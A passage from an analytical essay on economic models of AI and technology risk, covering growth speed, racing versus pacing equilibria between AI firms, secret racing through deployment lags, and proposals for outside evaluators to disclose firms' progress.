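The planner raises consumption until the gain from 1 percent more consumption equals the expected loss from the extra hazard. When γ is above 1, that gain shrinks towards zero as society grows richer, while the value of civilisation's future approaches a ceiling. The planner therefore accepts less and less hazard, and long-term survival is possible. When γ is below 1, the gain and the value of the future grow at the same rate, so the hazard settles at a positive level and a catastrophe is eventually certain, though slower growth can postpone it. When γ is 1, the hazard falls towards zero, but too slowly for civilisation to survive indefinitely.

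Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation uses a γ of 1.5 and technology growth of 2 percent a year. It starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They set the other parameters so that the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today and peaks about 25 years from now. The chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points, because civilisation would skip ten years of danger.

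With these numbers, the hazard eventually falls by only about 0.4 percent a year after its peak, so it takes about 170 years to halve. This result depends on sustained growth. If technology grew only as the fourth power of time, the hazard would fall so slowly that a catastrophe would be certain, while growth as the sixth power would be fast enough to avoid that certainty.

The December 2025 version restates the conclusion in terms of the speed that minimises risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that this speed is typically positive "and may easily be high". Below that speed, faster growth raises consumption and lowers cumulative risk, so there is no trade-off between prosperity and safety.

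### When experiments become riskier at speed

This conclusion weakens if progress itself is dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider a hazard that rises with the speed of technological progress, v, in proportion to v^ζ. Each unit of progress takes 1/v years, so it adds a cumulative hazard proportional to v^(ζ−1).

If ζ is 1, speed doesn't affect the cumulative hazard, as with a tripwire. If ζ is below 1, faster progress is safer. If ζ is above 1, the hazard is convex in the rate of experimentation and faster progress is more dangerous. For instance, if ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the hazard rate and halves the time, so the cumulative hazard doubles. Running several risky experiments at once might have this effect if it overwhelmed the people who deal with accidents.

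With state hazard added, an intermediate speed is safest. Suppose capability advances by one unit at a speed of v units a month, with a state hazard of 0.01 a month and a step hazard of v² a month. The cumulative hazard is then 0.01/v + v, which is lowest at a speed of 0.1, when the advance takes ten months and carries an 18 percent risk. Taking either five or twenty months raises the risk to 22 percent.

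A lower state hazard would reduce the best speed, but the best speed would be zero only if there were no state hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner draw the same conclusion in a passage from the December 2025 version of their paper, quoted in 2PM's business blog post *Strategy* (2026). They add that permanent stagnation can reduce the risk from experiments by avoiding the most advanced ones, though the existing dangers would remain.

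Safety spending can make acceleration less dangerous. In the 2024 version, once the planner has begun to sacrifice consumption, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk if ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). With β = 2 and γ = 1.5, this limit rises from 1 to 5.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that this result depends on a generous assumption. In their formula, one sacrifice for safety protects against every experiment under way at the time. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works like this, since it costs the same however many biology laboratories are active. But if every laboratory has to buy its own safety equipment, the total cost rises with the number of laboratories.

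### Objections to the first hazard formula

Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* used a different hazard formula in its first draft, presented for discussion in 2019, and in its 2020 version. The hazard rose with the production of consumer goods and fell with the production of safety. New technology affected the hazard only through what people produced with it.

If growth stopped for a thousand years, the hazard in the model would stay constant. One commenter expected it to drop almost to zero instead, because nobody would be inventing dangerous technologies. The commenter also cited Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn, where one ball might destroy civilisation. Drawing faster would bring that ball out sooner but wouldn't change the chance of ever drawing it.

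According to a reply defending the model, the hazard does also depend on "experiments that might go wrong", but most of today's danger may come from things that already exist, such as nuclear weapons and an unstable climate. If the current hazard were 1 percent a century, stopping growth might lower it only to 0.8 percent.

That is a reasonable guess about nuclear weapons, which remain dangerous even when nobody is improving them. It is much less convincing for a company about to train an AI system unlike any before it, because most of the danger may come from the next advance. The 2024 version partly addresses this objection by treating risk from progress separately.

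According to *Summary*, a digest of his paper, the philosopher David Thorstad made a related criticism: consumption drives risk in the 2020 model, whereas technology growth plausibly drives the most worrying risks. Without the link to consumption, the model gives little reason to expect rich societies to become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model is robust to his criticism, and its hazard depends directly on technology. But they still assume that a society can always lower the hazard by holding consumption steady and spending all the gains from new technology on safety. If money could not buy protection from some technology, the hazard might never fall.

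A third objection is to the assumption of a planner. In a comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman argued that much of the danger comes from competition rather than poverty, because countries build dangerous technologies for fear of falling behind, and becoming richer does not remove that fear. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn their result. This is a large concession for AI, because a race between companies is the kind of failure that assuming a planner rules out.

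### Where the cases for speed and pacing conflict

State hazard alone can support either speed or pacing, depending on what improves safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety improves with time alone. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, it improves with better technology and greater wealth, so a general slowdown delays safety too.

In the rule for a short pause, this disagreement is about the value of m, which is how much safety knowledge grows in a month without progress in capability. Pacing is better than speed if m is large enough. If m is zero, speed is better because a pause only adds exposure to existing dangers.

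Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which their conclusion reverses. The hazard is proportional to the level of technology, but at any given level it falls over time, as (1 + t)^(−2), because some safety measures improve on their own. If technology grows like (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is 14 percent. If it grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

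Their argument also concerns faster progress in every technology at once. They note that promoting vaccines while discouraging technologies that make pathogens easier to engineer may reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. Pacing AI capability while safety research continues is similarly selective, so their main result does not count against it.

The danger from other technologies also doesn't justify much haste over a few months. A risk of 0.1 percent a year is about 0.00008 a month. If safety knowledge grows by 5 percent a month, waiting another month is worthwhile as long as the AI hazard still ahead exceeds about 0.0017, or a 0.17 percent chance of catastrophe. The calculation changes if the company already holds dangerous AI systems, because their state hazard adds to the risk of waiting.

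At 2 percent growth a year, society would become only 3 percent richer over the 18 months of Gan's scenario, which would hardly change how much it was willing to spend on safety. The wealth argument is much stronger over a century, or if AI makes the economy grow far faster than it does today.

Over a few years, then, the case for pacing depends mainly on how much safety improves with time alone. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's extension of *Technology Speed Limits*, a dangerous technology can become safe as researchers and institutions find ways to limit its harms. They assume that this happens at the same rate or more slowly at higher levels of the technology. If the rate were 5 percent a month at a low level and 2 percent at a high one, the technology would have a 45 percent chance of becoming safe during a year's wait at the low level and a 21 percent chance at the high one.

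## Two firms racing under a shared hazard

A planner who controls all AI development only has to decide whether waiting a month is worthwhile, but a firm with a rival also has to consider what the rival will do during that month. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, the rival immediately sees that the firm is waiting and can change its own speed in response.

Until a catastrophe ends both firms' profits, firm i earns profit at the rate

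e^(αA_i − βA_j),

where A_i is its own capability and A_j is its rival's. The number α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β measures how much it loses from its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow if they advance together. Firms discount later profits at a rate r, which has to exceed α − β, because otherwise an endless race without a catastrophe would be worth an infinite amount.

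The examples below use α = 2, β = 1, a discount rate r of 3 and a safety speed g of 0.5. One more unit of capability then multiplies a firm's own profit by about 7.4 and divides its rival's by about 2.7. Only the ratios between the rates matter, so one unit of time can be taken as 30 years. The discount rate is then 10 percent a year, a hazard of 0.3 is 1 percent a year, and two racing firms' profits grow by only about 3 percent a year. Profit growth in the model can never exceed the discount rate, which makes the model a poor fit for AI companies in a boom.

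### Racing and pacing as complete plans

A firm that follows the racing strategy develops at full speed in every situation. The pacing strategy has more parts:

- If the firms are tied below the safety threshold, both race, since there is no danger there.
- If they are tied at the threshold, both develop at speed g.
- If they are tied slightly above it, both pause until safety catches up.
- If they are tied far above it, both race forever.
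- If one firm is ahead, the follower races until it catches up. The leader chooses its best response to this: it races to some distance above the threshold, which may be zero or infinite, and then holds back until safety or its rival catches up.

A leader that waits at the threshold gives up its lead, but it faces no danger while it waits and ends up in a tie from which both firms can pace safely. With a constant hazard above the threshold, the leader either holds back at once or races forever. With a linear hazard, a leader already above the threshold sometimes does best to race a little further before pausing.

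Each firm's strategy depends only on the current state, which consists of the two firms' capabilities and the safety threshold. Fudenberg and Koh look for a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which neither firm can gain by changing its strategy, whatever the state. Because these strategies don't depend on the game's history, restraint in this part of the paper does not rely on punishing a rival for its earlier actions.

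In continuous time, the firms' plans may not determine a single path. Suppose both firms plan to pace exactly at the threshold and race everywhere else. When they reach the threshold, they could stay there or pass straight through, because slowing down for a single instant has no effect on capability. Fudenberg and Koh allow either path and assume that each firm values the plans by the best path those plans permit.

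### The effective hazard

Suppose first that the hazard is a constant λ everywhere above the threshold. Two firms that race from the threshold see their profits grow at the rate α − β, while discounting and the hazard reduce what those profits are worth. For each unit of current profit, racing is worth

R = 1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

When the hazard rises during the race, R is harder to calculate, but we can still ask which constant hazard would give the same value. Fudenberg and Koh call this the effective hazard:

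λ_eff = 1/R − (r − α + β).

It is also a weighted average of the hazards the firms face over time, with each date weighted by the share of the racing payoff that a firm expects to earn then. Distant dates get little weight because firms discount them and may not survive that long.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard is about 6.41 times the safety gap and rises without limit, by 3.2 for every unit of time the firms race. The effective hazard is only 0.9, which the actual hazard passes after 0.28 units of time. A race can therefore look moderately risky to the firms that start it and still become extremely dangerous later.

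### The lower cutoff

If both firms pace at the threshold, they face no hazard and their profits grow at the rate g(α − β). Pacing is then worth

P = 1/(r − g(α − β)).

Comparing the two formulas, pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ_eff ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that both firms give up by pacing. In the running example it is 0.5.

Below this cutoff, permanent pacing cannot be an equilibrium, because either firm can guarantee itself at least the racing payoff R, whatever its rival does. If one firm breaks away and races forever, its rival can never overtake it, because the rival cannot develop faster than full speed. The frontier and the hazard therefore move exactly as they would in a joint race. The rival's capability is at most what it would have been in that race, so the firm that broke away earns at least as much at every date as it would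 have if both had raced.

Above the cutoff, neither firm benefits from breaking away. If one pulls ahead, its rival immediately races after it, so it never gains a useful lead. The most it can get from an endless race is therefore R, which is now less than P.

### The upper cutoff

To find when racing stops being an equilibrium, take a firm that is ahead and exactly at the threshold, with a rival that will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to speed g, its profit grows at the rate gα − β, because its own progress is slower and its rival's is not. As long as it stays ahead, it faces no hazard. If its lead were so large that it never ran out, slowing down would be worth

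1/(r + β − gα).

This exceeds R when λ_eff is above (1 − g)α, which is 1.0 in the example.

Real leads do run out, but the cutoff is the same for a short slowdown. Write B for r + β − gα. If the leader paces for a time h, while it is still ahead, and then goes back to racing, its payoff changes by

(1 − e^(−Bh))(1/B − R).

The sign depends only on whether 1/B is larger than R. Above the cutoff, then, even a brief slowdown pays.

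This argument applies only when one firm is strictly ahead. If a firm is tied with a rival that always races, slowing down does not improve safety, because the rival then sets the frontier. But in a Markov perfect equilibrium, each firm's strategy must be a best response in every state, including those with a leader, so a plan to race everywhere is not credible if a leader would rather slow down. A tied firm may then have a reason to drop slightly behind, since its rival would become the leader and might slow down too.

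The table shows all three payoffs for three constant hazards.

| Constant hazard | Both pace | Both race | Leader slows against a racer | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.333 | Racing only |
| 0.7 | 0.400 | 0.370 | 0.333 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.3125 | 0.333 | Pacing only |

On the 30-year scale, pacing is worth 12 years of current profit. Racing is worth about 13 years at the lowest hazard, 11 at the middle and 9 at the highest.

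### Why both outcomes are possible in between

The band between the cutoffs has width

(1 − g)α − (1 − g)(α − β) = (1 − g)β.

A firm that slows from full speed to g gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. It gets back (1 − g)β only if its rival slows too, because the rival's progress then hurts it less. The band is therefore as wide as the benefit the firm gets from its rival slowing. If rivals did each other no harm, β would be zero and the two cutoffs would be the same.

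Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the band with the linear hazard described above, whose effective hazard is 0.9. The leader starts at the threshold with a capability of 0.2, and the follower starts at 0.1. If the leader slows to speed g, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. What happens next decides whether slowing was worthwhile:

- If both firms then pace, slowing is worth about 0.370 for each unit of the leader's initial profit.
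- If the follower keeps racing and the leader joins it, slowing is worth 0.3396.
- If the leader never slows and both race from the start, the leader gets 0.3448.

The leader would lose only about 1.5 percent by slowing alone, but that is enough to keep it racing. The follower also has a reason not to hold back, because the longer it takes to catch up, the longer the leader must wait for joint pacing and the less attractive waiting becomes.

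Even firms that follow the pacing strategy may race forever if they start too far above the threshold. At a constant hazard of 0.7, two tied firms prefer waiting to racing only if the safety gap is less than about 0.035. Racing firms reach that gap in 0.07 units of time, or about two years on the 30-year scale. At a hazard of 1.2, the limit is about 0.093, which they reach after five and a half years. Higher hazards make firms more willing to wait in this example, but a pacing equilibrium may not prevent a race if AI systems are already well beyond what safety work can handle.

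### Is this a prisoner's dilemma?

Axios described the AI companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma in which no company can afford to slow down alone. Whether this is right depends on the hazard and on whether the firms can respond to each other. Suppose each firm had to choose once, at the start, between racing forever and pacing forever. The same profit function then gives these payoffs:

| Constant hazard | Both pace | Both race | Race against a pacer | Pace against a racer |
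|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.556 | 0.303 |
| 0.7 | 0.400 | 0.370 | 0.455 | 0.270 |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.3125 | 0.370 | 0.238 |

At a hazard of 0.7 this is a prisoner's dilemma, since each firm does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would prefer joint pacing. With a constant hazard, the same holds for the one-off choice at any hazard between 0.5 and 1.0. At 0.3 there is no dilemma, because both firms prefer a joint race to joint pacing. At 1.2 a firm prefers to pace if its rival does.

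In the actual game, no firm can earn 0.455 by breaking away, because its rival sees it pull ahead and starts racing at once. Breaking away therefore earns at most 0.370. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination problem, in which each firm is willing to pace if it expects the other to do the same. This depends on each firm seeing its rival's progress immediately. If progress is hidden, some of the temptation to break away returns.

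Some public statements by the companies' leaders are consistent with a coordination problem. In *Racing to Ruin*, their earlier paper on a related game, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount an exchange at the World Economic Forum that January. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Neither answer shows that pacing would be more profitable, since both men may care about more than profit.

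In a coordination problem, firms' beliefs about each other can decide the outcome. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* because he thought it would help establish common knowledge that the industry may need ways to coordinate. In the middle band, a public signal could move firms from racing to pacing without changing anyone's profits. At a hazard of 0.3, it would have no such effect because the firms already know that they prefer to race.

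### Faster safety work, higher hazards and patience

Dividing both conditions by 1 − g expresses them in terms of the ratio λ_eff/(1 − g). Pacing is an equilibrium when this ratio is at least α − β, and racing is an equilibrium when it is at most α. Raising the ratio therefore makes pacing easier to sustain and racing harder. Fudenberg and Koh prove that faster safety work never lowers the ratio.

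With a constant hazard of 0.7, for example, raising the safety speed from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the cutoffs from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.3 and 0.6. Racing is then no longer an equilibrium, because firms have less to gain from going faster than safety while the hazard above the threshold is unchanged.

With a linear hazard, faster safety work also makes the race less dangerous, because the gap between capability and safety grows more slowly. The next table gives the cutoffs in terms of the hazard's slope, κ.

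| Safety speed g | Racing only if κ is below | Pacing only if κ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.90 | 7.45 |
| 0.9 | 2.19 | 4.75 |
| 0.99 | 2.02 | 4.08 |
| Approaching 1 | 2 | 4 |

The cutoffs fall as safety speeds up, but not to zero. As g approaches 1, the effective hazard approaches κ(1 − g)/(r − α + β). The extra profit growth from racing is also proportional to 1 − g, so the two shrink together and their ratio stays the same. The lower cutoff approaches (α − β)(r − α + β) and the upper one approaches α(r − α + β). If κ is 3, racing remains an equilibrium however close g gets to 1.

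Faster safety work still delays catastrophe considerably in such a race. At a slope of 2, racing firms reach a 50 percent chance of catastrophe after 1.2 units of time if g is 0.5, and after 8.3 units if g is 0.99.

The conclusion changes if the hazard jumps at the threshold. If the hazard is 0.3 everywhere above the threshold, pacing becomes possible once g reaches 0.7, and racing stops being an equilibrium once g passes 0.85. Whether very fast safety work can end a race therefore depends on whether even a small overshoot is dangerous.

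Raising the hazard at every gap also favours pacing, but the experimental evidence that people respond this way is weak. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe move advanced a player by 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earned a larger immediate payoff, but it raised that player's risk of a setback. Increasing the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent did not significantly change how often participants chose the unsafe move.

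Participants responded more to each other. They were more likely to play unsafe when they were behind or after their opponent had done so, and they tended to be more careful when ahead. This resembles the pacing strategy, in which followers race and leaders hold back. But the experiment does not test the main mechanism of Fudenberg and Koh's model, because the setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, so one player's caution could not protect the other.

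Patience matters only if the hazard rises during the race, because a patient firm gives more weight to the later, more dangerous part. With a slope of 2.5 and a safety speed of 0.5, cutting the discount rate from 3 to 2 raises the effective hazard from 0.45 to 0.61. This is above the lower cutoff of 0.5, so pacing becomes possible. If the hazard is constant, the discount rate drops out of both conditions.

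### Why lower danger can lead to catastrophe

At a constant hazard of 0.3, the two firms race forever. Their chance of surviving to time t is e^(−0.3t), which falls towards zero, so a catastrophe is eventually certain. At a hazard of 1.2, they can pace from the threshold, and there is never a catastrophe. The less dangerous technology leads to the worse outcome because the firms are willing to race with it.

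The reversal happens only at a cutoff. If the firms race either way, a lower hazard still means less risk. The chance of catastrophe within the first unit of time is 39 percent at a hazard of 0.49 and 26 percent at 0.3. But at a hazard of 0.51, pacing is an equilibrium, and it carries no risk. Safety work that slightly reduces the hazard at every gap could greatly increase the risk if it lowered the hazard from 0.51 to 0.49. Safety work that moves the threshold faster does not have this effect in the model.

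Below the lower cutoff, both firms prefer the joint race, which gives each 0.435, to joint pacing, which would give each 0.400. Their racing is therefore not a failure to cooperate, and they would not sign a binding agreement to pace even if they could. The conflict is between the firms and everyone else who would suffer from the catastrophe.

A firm that maximizes expected profit can prefer racing even though racing is certain to destroy it eventually. After ten units of time, a racing firm has only a 5 percent chance of having survived, but if it has, its profit is 148 times what it would have been under pacing. Its expected profit is therefore 7.4 times as high. With a constant hazard of 0.3, racing has the higher expected profit at every later date too, so even a very patient firm would race.

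This result depends on profits being able to grow exponentially forever and on firms caring only about expected profit. Unlike the people in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, these firms never become more cautious as they grow richer. Owners who would refuse to trade a safe fortune for a 5 percent chance of one 148 times as large would pace at hazards where these firms race.

Allowing more complicated strategies does not rescue pacing. A firm can still secure the racing payoff alone, so permanent pacing fails below the lower cutoff even if firms can respond to everything that has happened before. Fudenberg and Koh show that endless joint racing from the threshold is the only possible outcome if, in addition,

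r + λ_eff > (α² + β²)/(α − β).

In the running example, the left-hand side is 3.3 and the right-hand side is 5, so the theorem does not rule out other patterns, such as firms developing in turns.

The game in *Racing to Ruin* gives a similar result without an endless race. All of the danger is step hazard, a firm that stops can never restart, and each firm sees immediately if its rival stops. With the profit function used above, the firms stop when the hazard reaches α, because the expected loss from one more small advance would then equal the profit it adds. If the hazard is κ times the leading firm's capability, the frontier stops at α/κ, with a cumulative hazard of α²/(2κ). With α = 2, a slope of 4 leads to a 39 percent chance of catastrophe, while a slope of 1 leads to 86 percent. A firm without a rival would stop at the same point, so competition doesn't explain why the safer technology,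 the one with the lower slope, is more deadly in this example.

The reversal is much milder in Gan's model of racing laboratories, where the hazard is never zero and each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on capability research. In his main scenario, making safety research 25 percent more productive would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the laboratories did not react. But they raise the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 to 61 percent, so the probability falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements he tests, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain.

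### Counting more than lost profits

In this model, firms lose only their future profits in a catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms counted any social losses, pacing would be easier to sustain and endless racing would be an equilibrium in fewer cases, but they do not quantify these effects.

A simple extension gives an idea of the size. Suppose a catastrophe costs each firm an additional amount equal to L times its current rate of profit. With a constant hazard, racing is then worth

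(1 − λL)/(r − α + β + λ).

Safe pacing is still worth 0.4 because it carries no risk. Repeating the two comparisons gives a lower cutoff of 0.2/(0.4 + L) and an upper cutoff of 1/(1 + 3L). The table expresses the additional loss as a multiple of the value of a safely pacing firm.

| Additional loss the firm counts | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Equal to the firm's value | 0.25 | 0.45 |
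| Twice the firm's value | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Nine times the firm's value | 0.05 | 0.08 |

At a hazard of 0.3, firms that care only about profit always race. If they also count an additional loss equal to their own value, pacing becomes possible, and if that additional loss is twice their own value, racing is no longer an equilibrium. The harm to the world from losing human control over AI would far exceed twice the value of two companies, so firms that counted even a small part of it would behave very differently.

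Ordinary legal liability would do little to make the firms count the harm a catastrophe does to others, because the catastrophe would also destroy the profits from which they would pay. Charging firms in advance, for example through compulsory insurance whose price rises with the safety gap, would work better in the model, but someone would have to measure the gap.

The firms ignore benefits to customers as well as losses to outsiders, and Gan notes that his comparison between racing and coordination leaves out both. Customers may gain a great deal from more capable AI, and counting those gains would make delay more harmful and push the cutoffs back up.

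## Punishment, hidden progress and late detection

In the equilibria described so far, firms base their choices only on current capabilities and the safety threshold. Firms that also consider past behavior can punish a rival for having raced. In many games, such threats make cooperation much easier. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, they add surprisingly little when firms see each other's progress immediately, but they matter more when progress is hidden.

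### The threat to race forever

When strategies can depend on the whole past, economists look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, neither firm can gain by changing its plan, no matter what has happened so far, including cheating. This rules out empty threats, because a firm must want to carry out a punishment when the time comes.

The simplest punishing strategy is the grim trigger, in which both firms pace until either one stops pacing, and then both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh prove that permanent pacing from the threshold is an equilibrium exactly when pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as joint racing at every capability level from the starting level upwards.

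The threat is credible only if a firm facing a rival that races forever would rather race too. Holding back by one unit of capability lowers the logarithm of the firm's profit by α and reduces the cumulative hazard by at most λ_max/(1 − g), where λ_max is the maximum hazard and g is the safety speed. With α = 2, g = 0.5 and a constant hazard of 0.7, holding back cuts the firm's profit to 14 percent of its racing level and raises its chance of survival by a factor of about four at most. Its expected profit therefore falls by at least 45 percent. In general, racing is a credible punishment if λ_max is no more than (1 − g)α.

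With the basic game's profit function, the condition for the grim trigger is the same lower cutoff as before. The more forgiving pacing strategy, in which followers catch up and both firms then return to pacing, works in all the same cases. But the grim trigger works for a much wider range of profit functions, which can differ between the firms.

The condition must hold for both firms, so the outcome depends on the one that gains more from racing. Suppose α is 2 for one firm and 2.5 for the other, with β = 1, a discount rate of 3 and the same hazard of 0.7. The first firm values pacing at 0.400 and racing at 0.370, as before. The second values pacing at 0.444 and racing at 0.455. The second firm will break away, and the threat of a race won't deter it because it prefers racing to pacing.

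For permanent pacing to be an equilibrium, pacing must be worth at least as much as racing at every capability level, including levels the firms have not yet reached. A firm might expect its profits to rise sharply once its systems can do most office work. If racing is worth more than pacing from that level on, permanent pacing is not an equilibrium even today, although the firms might still be able to pace at some lower levels.

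### Low hazards, a bound on risk and taking turns

Below the lower cutoff, firms cannot sustain permanent pacing even with strategies that depend on past play, and if they discount the future enough, joint racing is the only subgame-perfect outcome. Discounting matters because letting one firm build a large lead could eventually raise the firms' total profit above what joint racing gives them. A firm that discounts heavily gives little weight to such distant gains.

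Fudenberg and Koh also put an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe by any given date, across all subgame-perfect equilibria. They start from the payoff a firm can guarantee itself. It can always race, but at a high hazard it may do better by pausing, because its rival also wants to avoid a catastrophe. A better guarantee later in the game improves the guarantee earlier, and repeating this argument gives a minimum payoff. An equilibrium with too much early danger would leave the firms with less than this minimum, so no such equilibrium exists. The result requires a discount rate above α and a safety speed above 0.5.

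The bound is weak. It limits how soon a catastrophe can happen, but it rises towards 100 percent over time because the firms could face the danger later. In the running example with a safety speed of 0.6 and a hazard near 1, the minimum payoff equals the racing payoff, so the bound is no lower than the risk of racing. Even at a hazard of 20 and a safety speed of 0.9, the minimum payoff is only 9 percent above the racing payoff and about a tenth of the value of pacing.

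In some cases, firms that remember past moves can do better than steady pacing. They can take turns, with one racing while the other waits, and threaten to race forever if either breaks the pattern. Fudenberg and Koh show that this can work at a constant hazard between the two cutoffs if r + λ is less than α. The racing firm's profit then grows faster than discounting and danger reduce its value, so a future turn is worth waiting for.

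For example, if the discount rate falls to 1.2 and the hazard is 0.6, joint pacing is worth 1.43 units of current profit to each firm, while taking turns is worth more than 5. Each turn lasts more than twice as long as the one before, and the frontier spends longer and longer periods above the safety threshold, so a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. Firms that successfully cooperate by taking turns can leave everyone else much worse off than joint pacing would.

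### Racing in secret

A firm cannot respond to a rival's progress until it sees it, so Fudenberg and Koh add a deployment lag, L, the time between when a firm builds a capability internally and when rivals can see it. In this version of the game, a model earns profits and creates danger only once the firm deploys it. A pacing firm builds each model early, so that the model is exactly at the safety threshold when it is released.

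Now suppose one firm secretly starts to race. Its rival notices only when the first of the faster models comes out. The rival then starts racing too, but for another L units of time it can release only models that it built while it was pacing. By the time its own faster models appear, the cheater has a lead of (1 − g)L that the rival can never close. Measured from the release of the first faster model, secret racing is worth

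B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ e^(−(r − α + βg)s − Λ(s)) ds + e^(β(1 − g)L) ∫ from L to ∞ of e^(−(r − α + β)s − Λ(s)) ds,

where Λ(s) is the cumulative hazard after s units of racing. The first term covers the period when the rival's products still reflect pacing. The second covers the race that follows, and the factor in front of it is the lasting benefit of the lead.

In the running example (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5) with a constant hazard of 0.7, this simplifies to 0.4545 − 0.0842e^(−2.2L).

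| Deployment lag | Value of racing in secret | Value of pacing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.370 | 0.400 |
| 0.1 | 0.387 | 0.400 |
| 0.2 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.427 | 0.400 |
| Extremely long | 0.455 | 0.400 |

Pacing holds up to a detection lag of about 0.20, in units where full speed adds one unit of capability per unit of time. At that lag, the cheater's lead is only 0.1 units of capability. The last value, 0.455, is what a firm would earn by racing a rival that never reacts. A long enough lag therefore turns the coordination problem back into the prisoner's dilemma that immediate observation had removed.

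The hazard determines how much the lag matters:

- If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at every lag.
- If it is between the cutoffs and the hazard never reaches (1 − g)α, pacing survives up to a maximum lag, at which B(L) equals the value of pacing.
- If it is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing survives at any lag. No threat is necessary, because each firm would rather pace even if its rival never responded.

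Fudenberg and Koh do not fully settle the case where the hazard starts low and later rises above (1 − g)α. Pacing still fails in this case if secret racing is worth more, but they do not show that it succeeds otherwise.

Short lags make pacing possible but don't guarantee it, because joint racing also remains an equilibrium at every lag, even with a very high hazard. If the rival races whatever happens, a tied firm cannot reduce the danger by slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh use a weaker test for this result, the Nash equilibrium, which checks only whether a firm could gain by changing its plan at the start.

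### How long is too long?

The earlier examples used a time unit of 30 years, which gave a discount rate of 10 percent a year. With that unit, a lag of 0.20 is about six years, far longer than any AI company has kept a model to itself. But AI companies grow much faster than the firms in those examples. If everything happens ten times as fast, one unit is three years, joint racing raises profits by about 40 percent a year, and a hazard of 0.7 is about 23 percent a year.

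| Constant hazard | Longest lag for pacing | If one unit is 30 years | If one unit is 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | None | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 2.6 years | 3 months |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 5.9 years | 7 months |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 10 years | 13 months |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 18 years | 22 months |
| 1.0 or more | No limit | No limit | No limit |

On the faster timescale, real lags are long enough to matter. As evidence that internal and public capabilities differ, Fudenberg and Koh cite the *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026), a pilot assessment of the risks from misaligned AI agents inside companies by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that tests advanced AI systems. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) recounts that OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4.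 More recently, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have used models internally before releasing them, Anthropic with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and OpenAI with GPT-5.5. A six-month lag would be barely long enough to allow pacing at a hazard of 0.7, and too short at 0.6.

Detection lags may also grow. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views*, half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and 20 percent expected public release. One participant thought companies would train a large model, never release it, and sell only cheaper models derived from it. Rivals would then never see the full capability, which is worse for pacing than any fixed lag. Others expected commercial pressure, leaks and boasting to make the capabilities known.

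### What outside evaluators would have to reveal

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their progress before deployment, for example through an evaluator such as METR working inside the company. Amodei's September plan starts with the same measure. In the running example, evaluators make a difference only at hazards between 0.5 and 1.0. Within that range, they need to bring the lag below the limit but don't have to remove it completely.

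*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies report benchmark scores after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. At a hazard of 0.6 and on the three-year timescale, the longest workable lag is about 96 days, so this schedule would barely be fast enough. California's SB 53 already requires companies to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it doesn't specify what they must disclose about the models.

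Charnock and colleagues want companies to report sensitive details only to regulators and trusted third parties, partly because news that a company is moving computing power to internal use could push its competitors to accelerate. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the prospect of that acceleration is what deters cheating. A confidential report to a regulator would not shorten the lag unless the regulator could itself punish the company. As a compromise, evaluators could publish only whether a company has exceeded the agreed pace, which is all its rival needs to know.

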